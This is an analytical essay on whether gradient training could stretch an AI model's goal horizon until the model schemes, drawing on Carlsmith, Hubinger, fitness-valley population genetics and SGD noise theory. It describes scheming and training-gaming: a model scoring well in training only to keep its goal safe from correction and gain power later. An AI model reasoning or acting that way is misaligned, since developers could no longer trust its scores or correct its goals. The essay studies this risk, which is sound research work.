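# Fitness valleys and goal horizons: where the comparison between evolution and gradient-based training fails

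## The argument about goal horizons and its evolutionary comparison

In AI safety research, a scheming model is one that understands how its developers train it and aims for a high score in training only to gain power later, for itself or other AI systems. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, judged scheming a plausible result of ordinary training methods. He put the probability at roughly 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understands its own situation and learns from long real-world tasks.

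A schemer has to care about what happens after the period that training scores. One explanation of how it comes to care is that training gradually extends the model's concerns further into the future, since a model that cares about the far future has a motive to score well now. The usual reply is that the first small extensions don't improve the score. A model that cares about the next eleven minutes instead of the next ten has no more reason to scheme than before, so there is no extra reward for training to reinforce. Evolutionary biologists have argued over a similar problem since Darwin: how natural selection can build an organ that is useless until it is finished. How useful this comparison is depends on how closely the training of neural networks resembles evolution.

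### A model that collects gold coins

Suppose a developer trains a neural network to pick up gold coins in a game. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers. After each ten-minute attempt, the developer's software computes a reward of one point per coin, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the weights. It uses a small sample of attempts to estimate the gradient, which lists the rate at which the average reward would change as each weight changes. It then moves the weights $w$ a short way in the direction of the estimated gradient $\hat{g}$, to $w + \eta \hat{g}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and repeats. (It is called "descent" because training more commonly lowers an error, but here the same procedure raises a reward.) If $g$ is the true gradient, a small change $\delta$ to the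 weights alters the average reward by about $g \cdot \delta$. A much better model elsewhere in the space of possible weights has no influence on the step unless the average reward already rises in that direction from the current weights.

An episode is the span of time whose consequences affect the gradient. In the coin game it is ten minutes, provided that nothing after the tenth minute affects any update. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the unit developers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user, because the two can differ. He describes an agent that can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If the episode really is one day, training should teach the agent to take the point. In experiments that Krueger and colleagues published in 2020, simple agents trained directly on the reward gradient did learn this. Some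 agents trained with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, although the method nominally ignored later days. Training can therefore reward agents for effects further in the future than its designers intended.

A model's goal horizon is how far into the future its goal extends. This differs from the length of the tasks it can complete. A model that can complete only ten-minute tasks might still have a goal about coins a century from now. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the episode has ended. The goals "get coins in these ten minutes" and "get coins over all time" earn the same reward as long as the game never lets the model give up coins now for more later.

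The two goals start to differ once the model has situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is in training and what the training rewards. A model that wants coins over all time may then reason that a poor score would lead SGD to change its goal, and that it will collect more coins in the long run by scoring well until SGD can no longer change that goal. A model that aims for reward on the episode based on its understanding of the training process is training-gaming. If it does so to gain power later for itself or other AIs, it is scheming.

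### Where a beyond-episode goal could come from

In one family of explanations, the model develops a long-term goal first, for reasons unrelated to training-gaming. Carlsmith calls such goals training-game-independent. The coin collector might develop the goal "get coins over all time" early on, before it knows that other episodes exist, because this goal earns as much reward as the ten-minute version. The goal might also develop late, as when a science model that already understands its training acquires the goal of learning as much about the universe as it can.

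Goals may have no time limit by default. A model given five minutes for a maths problem could end up with the goal that the problem be solved at any time, even after the five minutes are up. Carlsmith offers a human parallel: evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people aim for such effects. However, the gradient never pushes directly for a goal that extends beyond the episode, and it pushes against one that lowers reward. If the maths model spends its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it scores badly. Developers can also look for such goals by offering a model that does not yet understand its training a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalising the second choice.

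The worry about unrewarded steps has little grip here. A longer horizon that costs nothing can appear without any reward to explain it.

The argument applies to the other family, which Carlsmith calls training-game-dependent. Here training creates the long-term goal because that goal causes training-gaming. His main version is the "nearest max-reward goal" story. By the time the coin collector becomes situationally aware, its goal is probably a little off. Suppose it collects round gold things and loses points when they are not coins. It now knows enough about its training to work out what earns points, so any change that connects this knowledge to its behaviour will raise its score. According to the story, the easiest such change, roughly the one that raises reward most steeply, turns the model into a schemer.

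Instead of making that change, SGD could correct the goal to coins on the episode, or make the model care about the reward itself. Scheming has the advantage that many goals could lead to it, since almost any goal might motivate scheming if it is long-term and ambitious enough. Carlsmith compares this to a neighbourhood with a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. But earlier training has already pulled the model towards something that training rewards, so the corrected goal may be closer than any of the schemer's goals. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes another disadvantage of scheming. A schemer needs the extra reasoning that it seeks reward only while this serves its long-term goal, and that reasoning may fade if training never uses it.

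### The objection from small steps

Which goal is nearest matters only if the gradient can point towards a schemer. Carlsmith argues that this would naively require a continuous path of tiny weight changes from the short-term goal to the schemer's goal, with each change improving reward. It is hard to see how a slightly longer horizon would improve reward. For example, if the model's horizon grows from ten minutes to eleven, but developers can still modify the model throughout the eleventh minute, it gains nothing by playing along with them.

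Suppose the horizon were a single adjustable quantity $h$, and let $J(h)$ be the average reward of a model with that horizon. SGD would then move $h$ in proportion to the slope $dJ/dh$. Suppose also that scheming starts only at some much larger value $h^*$, perhaps several years, when the model could expect to be beyond its developers' reach. Below $h^*$, the extra concern for the future might not change the model's behavior, so the slope would be zero. Or it might lead the model to spend part of its ten minutes on coins it will collect later, which would make the slope negative, and SGD would push the horizon back down. Reward may well be higher above $h^*$, but the slope below $h^*$ does not reflect this.

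Carlsmith also asks the reader to imagine a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It seems that no tiny adjustment to the strengths of his synapses would make him care chiefly about the distant future, partly because much more than a goal might have to change.

In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, whose account Carlsmith is questioning here, describes gradient descent taking a model that cares about gold coins in the next episode and making it care about gold coins "forever onwards". Hubinger calls this "a really short and simple modification", which Carlsmith restates as "one simple change", and never proposed that the horizon grows minute by minute. On his account, the change improves training performance immediately because the model already knows more about what its trainers want than its crude goals lead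 it to use. The model also already reasons from ends to means, so SGD only has to extend its horizon. With an unlimited horizon, the same reasoning will lead the model to conclude that it should do whatever training rewards, for now.

If that is right, there are no intermediate horizons to cross. Carlsmith doubts that the gradient could reflect the benefit of such an abrupt change. His doubt is reasonable, because a change that can be described in one phrase may still require many weights to move together. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Robert Kirk doubted that the change was even simple to describe. The model must be able to represent the long term before it can have long-term goals, and some habits that training instils, such as wrapping up a task for presentation, make sense only near the end of an episode.

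A long-term goal could also take hold gradually without its horizon passing through intermediate lengths. A drive with a long horizon might arise by chance among a model's many drives and produce a little scheming. SGD could then strengthen that drive step by step, because each increase in its influence raises reward. Hubinger described a similar process when a listener asked whether another change in his talk, the replacement of crude goals by a direct pointer to what the trainers want, could happen incrementally. In his answer, a new circuit starts to influence the model's actions, does better than the old ones, and gradually displaces them. Carlsmith grants that the gradient would reflect the benefit much more easily in such a case, though he would probably class the resulting goal as training-game-independent, since the drive has to appear before SGD can strengthen it.

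### Useless intermediates and the evolution of the eye

Evolution works on a population of organisms. Mutation changes their genes at random, and selection spreads the changes that help their carriers leave more offspring. Darwin's explanation of complex organs, as Gregory (2008) summarises it, is that slight chance improvements survive more often than other changes and so accumulate. Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of gene variants that comes from sampling in a finite population, and it can make a useless or mildly harmful variant common. Recombination joins genetic material from two parents, so one organism can inherit changes that arose in separate lineages.

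Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape whose points are possible genetic make-ups. A valley is a stretch of intermediate states that are less fit than the starting point and lie before a fitter state. Its depth is how much less fit they are, and its width is the number of steps needed to cross it. On a plateau, the intermediates are as fit as the starting point. Populations can cross both valleys and plateaus, at rates that mathematical models predict.

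Carlsmith states his objection in terms of gradients, but it is easy to restate in terms of fitness landscapes. A horizon of eleven minutes lies on a plateau if it doesn't reduce reward, and in a valley if it does so by distracting the model from the coins in front of it. A process that can only climb gets stuck in both cases. A process with some randomness can cross a plateau more easily than a valley, because entering a valley means moving against a steady push toward higher reward.

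In this form, the comparison counts against the step-by-step story. Darwin's critics argued that a rudimentary wing cannot lift its owner, so selection for flight could not have favoured the early stages of wings. Similarly, a slightly longer goal horizon seems to bring no benefit that training would reward.

The eye is evidence for the opposite view, because it could have evolved through small continuous improvements. Darwin admitted, in a passage of *The Origin of Species* that PBS reprints, that its formation by natural selection seemed "absurd in the highest degree", but he added that common sense had also once rejected the idea that the sun stands still while the earth turns. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated how long the process might take if selection constantly favoured any increase in the spatial detail that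 the organ can detect. Even on pessimistic assumptions, a flat light-sensitive patch would become an eye with a focusing lens in only a few hundred thousand years.

Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, explained what the early stages of eye evolution were useful for. Efficient light-sensitive pigments let an animal monitor how bright its surroundings are. Dark screening pigment then shades the receptor from one side, which lets the animal detect the direction of the light. Folded membranes hold more of the light-sensitive pigment, and focusing optics come last. Some of these parts are useful only once others are in place, but each supports useful behaviour when it appears.

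Fitness rose at every stage of the eye's evolution, so the eye is not an example of evolution crossing a valley. People had only imagined the valley, which is a reason to be less confident about other valleys we imagine. The wing is a related case. Feathers probably first kept animals warm, so the early stages were useful for reasons unrelated to flight. A defender of the step-by-step account of goal horizons could look for a similar side benefit. Carlsmith mentions a candidate in another context. "Coins over all time" might be a simpler goal than "coins in the next ten minutes", and the simpler goal might free capacity for collecting coins. But this would favour removing the time limit altogether, and it is less obvious why a limit of eleven minutes should be simpler than one of ten. To fully match the eye, each added minute would have to bring some benefit that training rewards.

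After setting out his objection, Carlsmith warns that intuitions about small improving steps can go wrong, citing "you can't evolve eyes" as an example. He adds that such intuitions are especially hard to trust in a space with an enormous number of dimensions. He suggests, crediting Richard Ngo, that SGD may work as well as it does because high-dimensional spaces routinely offer improving paths that nobody would have anticipated. In the one-number sketch, a flat stretch stops progress completely. With billions of weights, training may be able to get around it by changing something other than the horizon. Carlsmith still considers the need for small steps a relatively strong objection to stories in which training creates the schemer's goal, but he says that he has not analyzed it in depth and cannot rule out such transitions.

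### What the comparison assumes

A fact about evolution counts for or against the step-by-step story only if the two search processes are alike in the relevant respects. Evolution maintains many variants at once and tests whole organisms, whereas SGD maintains one set of weights and computes a slope, so an obstacle that stops one may not stop the other. Describing training as selection can hide this difference. Redwood Research, for instance, writes of the "fitness" of a motivation and predicts that fitness from how far a model with the motivation would bring about its own selection. This compares finished motivations and leaves open whether small steps lead from one to another. Some training does add a layer of selection among whole models. Carlsmith imagines a developer who has a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, then keeps the one that did best in the last game. He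 suspects that such outer layers often exert much weaker pressure than the gradient updates inside them.

The comparison also requires the two landscapes to be alike. Valleys in biological landscapes are no evidence about the reward landscape of a large network, because that landscape's shape depends partly on engineering. A speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* makes this point against reasoning from evolution to AI. Very deep networks were once hard to train because their landscape broke up into many small peaks. Engineers eased the problem with residual connections, which let signals skip some of the layers. Network designers can choose architectures whose landscapes are easy to climb, and they have a strong incentive to do so.

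Finally, the argument about goal horizons needs horizon lengths to form a series of neighbouring states. In genetics, two sequences are neighbours if a single mutation separates them. The argument treats ten minutes, eleven minutes, an hour and a year as neighbours in the same way, with small changes to the weights leading from each to the next. But a model may represent time in game steps or words of text instead of minutes, and its goal may not be separable from the rest of its behaviour. Carlsmith himself expects that a long-term goal could emerge from a tangle of impulses that never had a definite horizon. In such a model, there might be no setting of the weights that corresponds to a horizon of eleven minutes, and so no intermediate state for training to reward or leave unrewarded.

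## Mathematical models of populations crossing fitness valleys

In genetics, intermediate states are clear. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* gives a basic example of a valley in which two nucleotides, the chemical letters of genetic material, pair with each other in an RNA molecule. Changing one letter breaks the pair and harms the organism, and changing the other as well can repair the damage. Unless both letters change at once, every route from the old pair to the new one goes through a broken pair. Because the intermediate state is clear, biologists can calculate how many generations a population needs to cross the valley, which is much harder to do for goal horizons.

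The usual model has $N$ individuals that reproduce asexually. An ordinary individual has fitness 1. One mutation lowers fitness to $1-\delta$, so with $\delta = 0.01$ its carriers leave on average 1% fewer offspring. A second mutation raises fitness to $1+s$. Each mutation happens with probability $\mu$ per individual per generation. Most new mutations, even beneficial ones, disappear within a few generations because their few carriers happen to leave no offspring. In this model a new double mutant survives and spreads with a probability of about $s$. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, worked out how long a population takes to cross a valley, for any population size and any number of intermediates, and described two quite different ways it can cross.

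### Small populations drift into the valley

The number of carriers of the harmful mutation fluctuates by chance, and in a small population of, say, a hundred, a run of luck can spread the mutation to every member. Geneticists then say that the mutation has fixed. The whole population is now in the valley, with no fitter relatives left to compete against, and the second mutation can fix too. This two-step process is called sequential fixation.

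A single new carrier of the harmful mutation has descendants that take over the population with probability

$$\rho = \frac{e^{\delta}-1}{e^{N\delta}-1}.$$

If $N\delta$ is well below 1, $\rho$ is close to $1/N$, the probability for a neutral mutation, so selection makes almost no difference. If $N\delta$ is large, $\rho$ is close to $\delta e^{-N\delta}$ and falls exponentially as the population grows. For a mutation that reduces fitness by 1%, the probability is about 1 in 170 in a population of 100, 1 in 2.2 million in a population of 1,000, and $10^{-4345}$ in a population of a million. A larger population produces more mutants, but only in proportion to $N$, which is far too little to offset the exponential fall in $\rho$.

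The expected wait is about $1/(N\mu\rho)$ generations for the first mutation to fix, plus $1/(N\mu(s+\delta))$ for the second. The second mutation has an advantage of $s+\delta$ because all its competitors carry the harmful first mutation. For $N = 100$, $\mu = 10^{-6}$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $s = 0.1$, the total is 1.8 million generations, nearly all of it waiting for the first mutation to fix.

Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, found that a large population can get the same benefit by splitting into small groups, because the group that crosses the valley fastest can spread the better genotype to the others through migration. But the gain is significant only if each group is small enough that it would cross by sequential fixation in isolation.

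### Large populations tunnel through it

In a large population, harmful mutations almost never fix, but new mutations ensure that a few carriers are always present. Each new carrier founds a small lineage that dwindles. Occasionally, a member of such a lineage acquires the second mutation before the lineage dies out, and its descendants take over. Biologists call this process, in which most of the population never enters the valley, stochastic tunnelling.

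Suppose a population of a million has a mutation rate of $10^{-6}$ per step, the intermediate costs 1%, and a new double mutant has a 10% chance of spreading. One new single mutant then appears per generation. Its lineage shrinks by 1% a generation on average, so if we add up its members over all generations we get about $1/\delta = 100$. At any moment, then, about 100 of the million individuals are in the valley. Each has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of producing a double mutant, so a double mutant appears every 10,000 generations, and one in ten of these spreads. The expected wait is 100,000 generations. In symbols,

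$$\tau \approx \frac{\delta}{N\mu^2 s},$$

which agrees with the result of Weissman and colleagues for a clearly harmful intermediate when both mutations have the same rate.

If the intermediate's fitness disadvantage doubles to 2%, only about 50 individuals are in the valley at a time and the wait doubles to 200,000 generations. Adding a second intermediate, with both at a 1% disadvantage, increases the wait to a billion generations. This is because the double mutant now founds another dwindling lineage of about 100 members in total, which has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the triple mutant that can spread.

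(These figures assume that the mutations must happen in one particular order. If any order will do and all the intermediates are clearly harmful, the rates of the separate routes add up. With three mutations there are six orders, so the billion generations become about 170 million.)

A lineage that successfully crosses a fitness valley typically spends about 100 generations in it, but appears only after 100,000 generations. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) describes the same pattern in populations whose environment alternates between phases, where crossing is very rare but fast when it happens.

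On a plateau, $\delta$ is zero and lineages do not shrink on average. Most still die out soon, but about one in $T$ lasts for $T$ generations, and by then it has roughly $T$ members. Over its lifetime it has had about $T^2$ opportunities to mutate. Success becomes likely once $T^2\mu s$ reaches 1, so the lineages that matter are the rare ones that last about $1/\sqrt{\mu s}$ generations. The waiting time is

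$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{N\mu\sqrt{\mu s}},$$

or about 3,200 generations in the example, roughly a thirtieth of the wait at a cost of 1%. This figure is rougher than the one for the valley. A population that produces exactly one single mutant per generation lies on the boundary between two of the regimes that Weissman and colleagues analyse. Their formula for harmful intermediates is the same on both sides, but for neutral ones the formula for larger populations gives 4,000 generations, and near the boundary their predictions match simulations only to within about 30%. A second neutral intermediate lengthens the wait to some tens of thousands of generations, against a billion when both intermediates cost 1%.

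This also applies to intermediates that are nearly neutral. If an intermediate's fitness disadvantage is well below $2\sqrt{\mu s}$, about 0.06% in the example, its lineage succeeds or dies out before selection has much effect on it. The same is true of very small advantages, so an intermediate that is only slightly fitter than its ancestors gets the population across no faster than a neutral one would.

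Because there are two routes, the waiting time is longest at intermediate population sizes. With the numbers above, a population of 100 takes 1.8 million generations to cross the valley, a population of 1,000 takes about 100 million, and a population of a million takes 100,000. The population of 1,000 is too large for the harmful mutation to fix easily and too small to produce many lineages in the valley.

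Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, found a similar pattern when a population can either take an immediately beneficial mutation or cross a valley to something better. Populations of intermediate size are the "greediest", meaning the most likely to take the immediate gain even if it leads to a dead end. (Their formulas give a new beneficial mutant a probability of about $2s$ of spreading, so for the same $s$ their tunnelling times are half as long.)

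### Width matters more than depth

The earlier *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) used a different model to show that a valley's width matters much more than its depth. Each of $M$ individuals is a string of $L$ ones and zeros. One string is the peak, with fitness $\sigma$. Another, the portal, gives access to higher fitness and differs from the peak in $w$ places. All other strings have fitness 1 and make up the valley. In each generation, individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and each digit of their offspring flips with probability $\mu$. The population starts on the peak, and the run ends when any individual reaches the portal.

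The average time this takes is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{w!\,M\mu}\left(\frac{\ln\sigma}{\mu}\right)^{w-1}.$$

A lineage in the valley survives for about $1/\ln\sigma$ generations, so its chance of getting any particular mutation in that time is roughly $\mu/\ln\sigma$. It needs $w-1$ more mutations after the founding one, so this small probability is raised to the power $w-1$. The factor $w!$ counts the orders in which the mutations can occur. The valley's depth, which van Nimwegen and Crutchfield call the barrier height, enters only through the logarithm of $\sigma$, while its width sets the exponent. They averaged 250 simulated runs for each setting, with waiting times from about ten generations to a million. Their full theory predicted the averages well except for very shallow valleys.

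Even an infinitely deep valley can be crossed in finite time, because one offspring can occasionally carry all the required mutations at once. If the single mutant in the earlier one-intermediate example always died without offspring, a double mutant would still arise directly about once in a million generations and spread one time in ten, so the wait would be about ten million generations. Raising the intermediate's fitness disadvantage from 1% to 100% therefore multiplies the wait by 100, whereas adding another intermediate with a disadvantage of only 1% multiplies it by 10,000.

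The opposite holds for a particle that random heat motion pushes over an energy barrier. Its waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height and hardly depends on its width. The particle is unlikely to make the climb, but once it is on a long flat top it can wander across without resistance. A population enters a valley easily, because one mutation in one individual is enough, but it is unlikely to stay there because the fitter individuals on the peak keep reproducing faster. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield warn that this difference makes intuitions from physics misleading about evolution. They describe the particle as following a gradient with noise added, which is also a fair first description of SGD, so a rule about width that holds for populations may not hold for a network in training.

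Mathematicians have since extended the width result to changing environments. In *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), the environment goes through a repeating cycle of phases, and the rate at which a population crosses a valley of length $L$ is still proportional to $\mu^L$. An intermediate that is harmful on average could grow in number during a favourable phase, but the basic theorem assumes that this never happens. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* allows a single intermediate to grow during a single phase.

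### Neutral paths are faster still

A population may not have to enter a valley to reach a fitter genotype. Many mutations leave fitness unchanged, and genotypes of equal fitness that are one mutation apart can form large connected sets called neutral networks. A population drifts across such a network without gaining fitness until one of its members happens to be one mutation away from a fitter genotype. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield call the difficulty of searching so many genotypes an entropy barrier, and they found that populations cross these barriers orders of magnitude faster than fitness valleys.

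One study compared neutral search with valley crossing on a staircase of fitness levels. Each genotype had ten blocks of five binary digits, and a population of 500 had to set the blocks correctly one after another, with a mutation rate of 0.003 per digit. In one version, the population could reach each new level through neutral mutations alone. In the other, it first had to cross a valley two mutations wide, the narrowest the model allows. The valley kept the population at each level for 50 to 250 times as long. Slowing the neutral version by a similar amount required lengthening the blocks from five digits to twelve, which gives each block 128 times as many configurations.

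The gap widens at lower mutation rates. They consider a network in which each genotype has 60 neutral neighbours, the mutation rate is $10^{-6}$, and the valley is three mutations wide and lowers fitness by 1%. They estimate that the population would explore about a billion neutral genotypes before any individual crossed the valley. A population will therefore usually take a neutral path out if one exists, and otherwise will probably cross the valley at its narrowest point.

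Doubling the population cut the search time by a factor of about 1.7 instead of the expected 2, because members of a population are related and tend to cluster around the same genotypes. Doubling the mutation rate cut the time by a factor of about 2.5, because a higher rate spreads the population out as well as moving it faster.

Mutation can also make a shallow valley act like a plateau. If mutation moves individuals off the peak faster than selection replaces them, the population loses the peak and spreads through the valley as if fitness were equal everywhere. In simulations with 250 individuals, ten digits and a mutation rate of 0.005, this happened when the peak's advantage was below about 6%.

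There may also be an uphill route around the valley. In *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes*, Krug (2019) discusses a case that Daniel Weinreich and colleagues measured. Five mutations in a bacterial gene together raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. They can occur in 120 orders, but every step raises resistance in only 18 of them. If mutations can also revert, the number of such paths grows to 27. The bacteria need only one of these paths to avoid the valley.

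Carlsmith credits Richard Ngo with the suspicion that spaces with very many dimensions offer unexpected improving paths. Krug's review also contains a more general result that bears on this. Suppose every possible sequence gets a random fitness between 0 and 1, independently of its neighbours, and take two very long sequences that differ at every position. If each mutation must bring the first sequence closer to the second, a path on which fitness rises at every step is likely only when the fitness gap between them is almost 1. If detours are allowed, a gap above 0.88 is enough for sequences with two letters. The estimated threshold falls to 0.51 with the four letters of DNA and 0.16 with the twenty amino acids of proteins. Real landscapes are not random in this way, and a population may never find a path that exists. Still, the calculation supports the idea that extra directions of movement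 can remove obstacles, even in a landscape with no helpful structure.

### Recombination can help or hinder

All the models so far assume asexual reproduction, so a single lineage has to collect every mutation. Recombination removes that requirement. But a double mutant that mates with an ordinary individual can also have children with only one of the mutations, which lowers their fitness without giving them the benefit of having both.

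Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, worked out which effect is larger for a valley with two mutations. The answer depends mainly on whether the recombination rate $r$ (the chance that reproduction separates the two genes) is above or below the final advantage $s$. When $r$ is below $s$, recombination rarely breaks up double mutants before they spread, and it can speed up the crossing. Crossing is usually fastest when $r$ is around $s/2$. When $r$ is well above $s$, recombination breaks up double mutants faster than selection can multiply them.

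In one of their examples, a population of 100 million crosses a valley where the intermediate has a fitness disadvantage of 0.005% and the final genotype has an advantage of 5%. At the best recombination rate, it crosses about 20 times faster than an asexual population, and at high rates about 200 times slower. Recombination helps most when the intermediate is moderately harmful. When the intermediate is effectively neutral, changing the recombination rate over seven orders of magnitude changes the waiting time by a factor of only about two. If the intermediate's disadvantage is more than half the final advantage, any recombination slows the crossing.

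The slowdown can be extreme. When recombination is frequent, double mutants can increase only if both mutations are already common, so that a carrier of one often mates with a carrier of the other. Each has to drift, against selection, to a frequency of about $\delta/s$. The chance of this falls exponentially with population size, and the waiting time is roughly

$$\tau \sim e^{N\delta^2/s}.$$

For the population of a million in the earlier example, both mutations would have to reach a frequency of about 10%. The wait was 100,000 generations without sex, but it is at least 10^300 generations with free recombination between the two genes. Mixing between lineages therefore does not always help to cross valleys, either in organisms or in search methods that copy them, such as artificial recombination of neural networks.

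### A test with digital organisms

It is very hard to track what becomes of every harmful mutation in a living population, so Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. In one set of experiments, they replaced every harmful mutation, as it arose, with a neutral or beneficial one. In the long run, these populations reached significantly lower fitness than the controls, when they should have done better if harmful mutations were only a burden.

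A second set of experiments looked for the mutations responsible. The researchers traced the line of descent from the starting organism to the most successful genotype in each population, and undid each harmful mutation along it to see what would have happened without it. Covert reports that 50 populations, evolving for 45,000 generations each, produced only 36 harmful mutations that later combined with others to open the way to new benefits. For 11 of these, the population's evolution stalled without the mutation. Such events are about as rare as the theory suggests, but over a long enough period they determined how far some populations evolved.

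Covert and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank or disappeared when they raised or lowered the mutation rate substantially, but persisted when they introduced recombination. When they disallowed neutral mutations, populations partly made up for the loss with pairs of mutations in which the second compensated for the harm of the first.

A mutation that starts out harmful can become beneficial as it spreads. In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) simulated populations of RNA molecules in which initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as initially beneficial ones without holding back improvement, partly because many of the harmful ones had become advantageous by the time they fixed. Both studies used simulated organisms, so they show that valley crossing can matter under the rules of selection and mutation, but not how often it has mattered in nature.

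### What each route requires

Sequential fixation requires worse variants to survive and replace better ones, which happens only where chance outweighs selection. Stochastic tunnelling requires many variants to exist at the same time. In the worked example, 100 individuals were in the valley while the rest of the million kept their fitness, so the failures barely harmed the population. Drift along a neutral network depends on random mutation that continues even when it brings no fitness benefit. Recombination needs separate lineages that exchange parts, but rarely enough for good combinations to last.

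SGD updates a single set of weights, so it can't keep a better copy while another explores, and it has no second lineage to exchange parts with. If goal horizons lie on a plateau, any movement towards a longer one would have to come from gradient noise or from side effects of changes that training does reward.

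## Mathematical models of noise in gradient descent

Because SGD has only one set of weights, a model can cross a valley only by getting worse itself. In the basic algorithm, as long as the steps are small, only gradient noise can move the weights against the average slope. This noise is the difference between the gradient estimated from a sample and the gradient over all the data. Researchers usually model it with the physics of a particle jostled by random heat motion.

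Most of this work describes training as lowering a loss $L$ instead of raising a reward, so the fitness landscape is inverted. Good solutions lie at the bottom of basins, and a valley of poor intermediates becomes a barrier between two basins. The barrier's height is how much the loss rises, and its width is how far the weights must move to cross it.

### Learning rate over batch size as a temperature

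Consider a single weight $\theta$. At each step, SGD averages the gradient over a batch of $B$ randomly chosen samples and moves the weight to

$$\theta - \eta L'(\theta) + \eta\xi,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, also called the learning rate, and $\xi$ is the noise. If gradients from single samples have variance $\sigma^2$, the average over a batch has variance $\sigma^2/B$.

Over $n$ steps on a constant slope, the slope moves the weight by $n\eta L'$. The random kicks partly cancel, and their total has variance $n\eta^2\sigma^2/B$. Now measure time as $t = n\eta$. The slope then moves the weight by $L'$ per unit of time, while the variance grows by $\eta\sigma^2/B$. For a particle at temperature $T$ in the same units, the variance grows by $2T$, so

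$$T = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}.$$

In one model of this noise, the parameters $\theta$ are the position of a particle that moves downhill on the loss $L(\theta)$ while also moving randomly, as if heated to a temperature $T$. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch raises $T$. In the long run, the particle is at $\theta$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)/T}$, so it spends most of its time where the loss is low but sometimes visits places where it is high.

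In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated how long a particle takes to escape from a basin. For one weight, his result is

$$\tau \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{L''(a)\,|L''(b)|}}\; e^{\Delta L/T}.$$

Here $a$ is the bottom of the basin, $b$ is the top of the barrier, and $\Delta L$ is the barrier's height. The second derivatives measure how sharply the loss curves at each point. The formula holds when $\Delta L$ is large compared with $T$.

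Suppose both curvatures are 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. If the barrier is 10 times the temperature, the exponential factor is about 22,000 and the escape takes about 14 million steps. If it is 20 times the temperature, the factor is 485 million and the escape takes about 300 billion steps. Doubling the batch size is enough to get from the first case to the second. (*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper from 2026, applies the same law to networks that suddenly improve on new data long after they have fitted their training data.)

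### Height against width

For the population of a million in the earlier example, doubling the intermediate's fitness disadvantage only doubled the wait, while adding a second intermediate multiplied it by 10,000. For the particle, doubling the barrier's height from 10 to 20 times the temperature multiplies the wait by 22,000. Stretching the landscape to twice its width at the same height divides both curvatures by four, so the wait only quadruples.

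This contrast also appears between computer algorithms. *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) compares three search procedures on valleys of adjustable length and depth. One is a simple evolutionary algorithm that never accepts a worse solution, so it must cross the valley in a single mutation. Its expected time grows exponentially with the valley's length. The other two keep one solution, change it one digit at a time and sometimes accept a worse one. Their expected time depends mainly on the valley's depth.

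One of those two procedures comes from population genetics. It describes a population in which mutations are so rare that nearly everyone has the same genotype, and accepts a change with the probability that a new mutation would spread to the whole population. Small populations drift into a valley this way, so SGD under the temperature approximation resembles a small population more than a large one. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield mention older models of evolution that use the same mathematics, with population size in place of $1/T$, and object that these models require the whole population to cross the valley together.

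Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, extended the exponential law to landscapes with any finite number of basins. They proved upper and lower bounds on the average time SGD takes to reach the lowest basin, and both grow as $e^{E/\eta}$. The quantity $E$ depends on the noise and on the hardest climb that SGD may have to make, which need not be on the direct route. In their two-dimensional example, SGD starts in a middle basin between the lowest basin and another fairly deep one. Some runs fall into the other deep basin first, and climbing back out accounts for most of the average time. Over 500 runs at each learning rate, the average time grew with $1/\eta$ almost exactly as predicted.

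If a landscape has no basin except the lowest, $E$ is zero and the exponential delay disappears. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) similarly argues that a barrier can trap SGD for an extremely long time, but not if SGD can leave by another path along which the loss never rises.

### Real noise is uneven

The single temperature assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that in neural networks it tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Shortly after SGD starts from the bottom of a basin, the expected rise in loss is about

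$$\frac{t}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $H$ contains the curvatures and $\Sigma$ the noise in each direction. If the two line up, this is half of $t$ times the sum of curvature times noise over all directions. The same total amount of noise therefore raises the loss faster when most of it lies in the steep directions, and SGD leaves sharp basins faster than a process with equal noise would.

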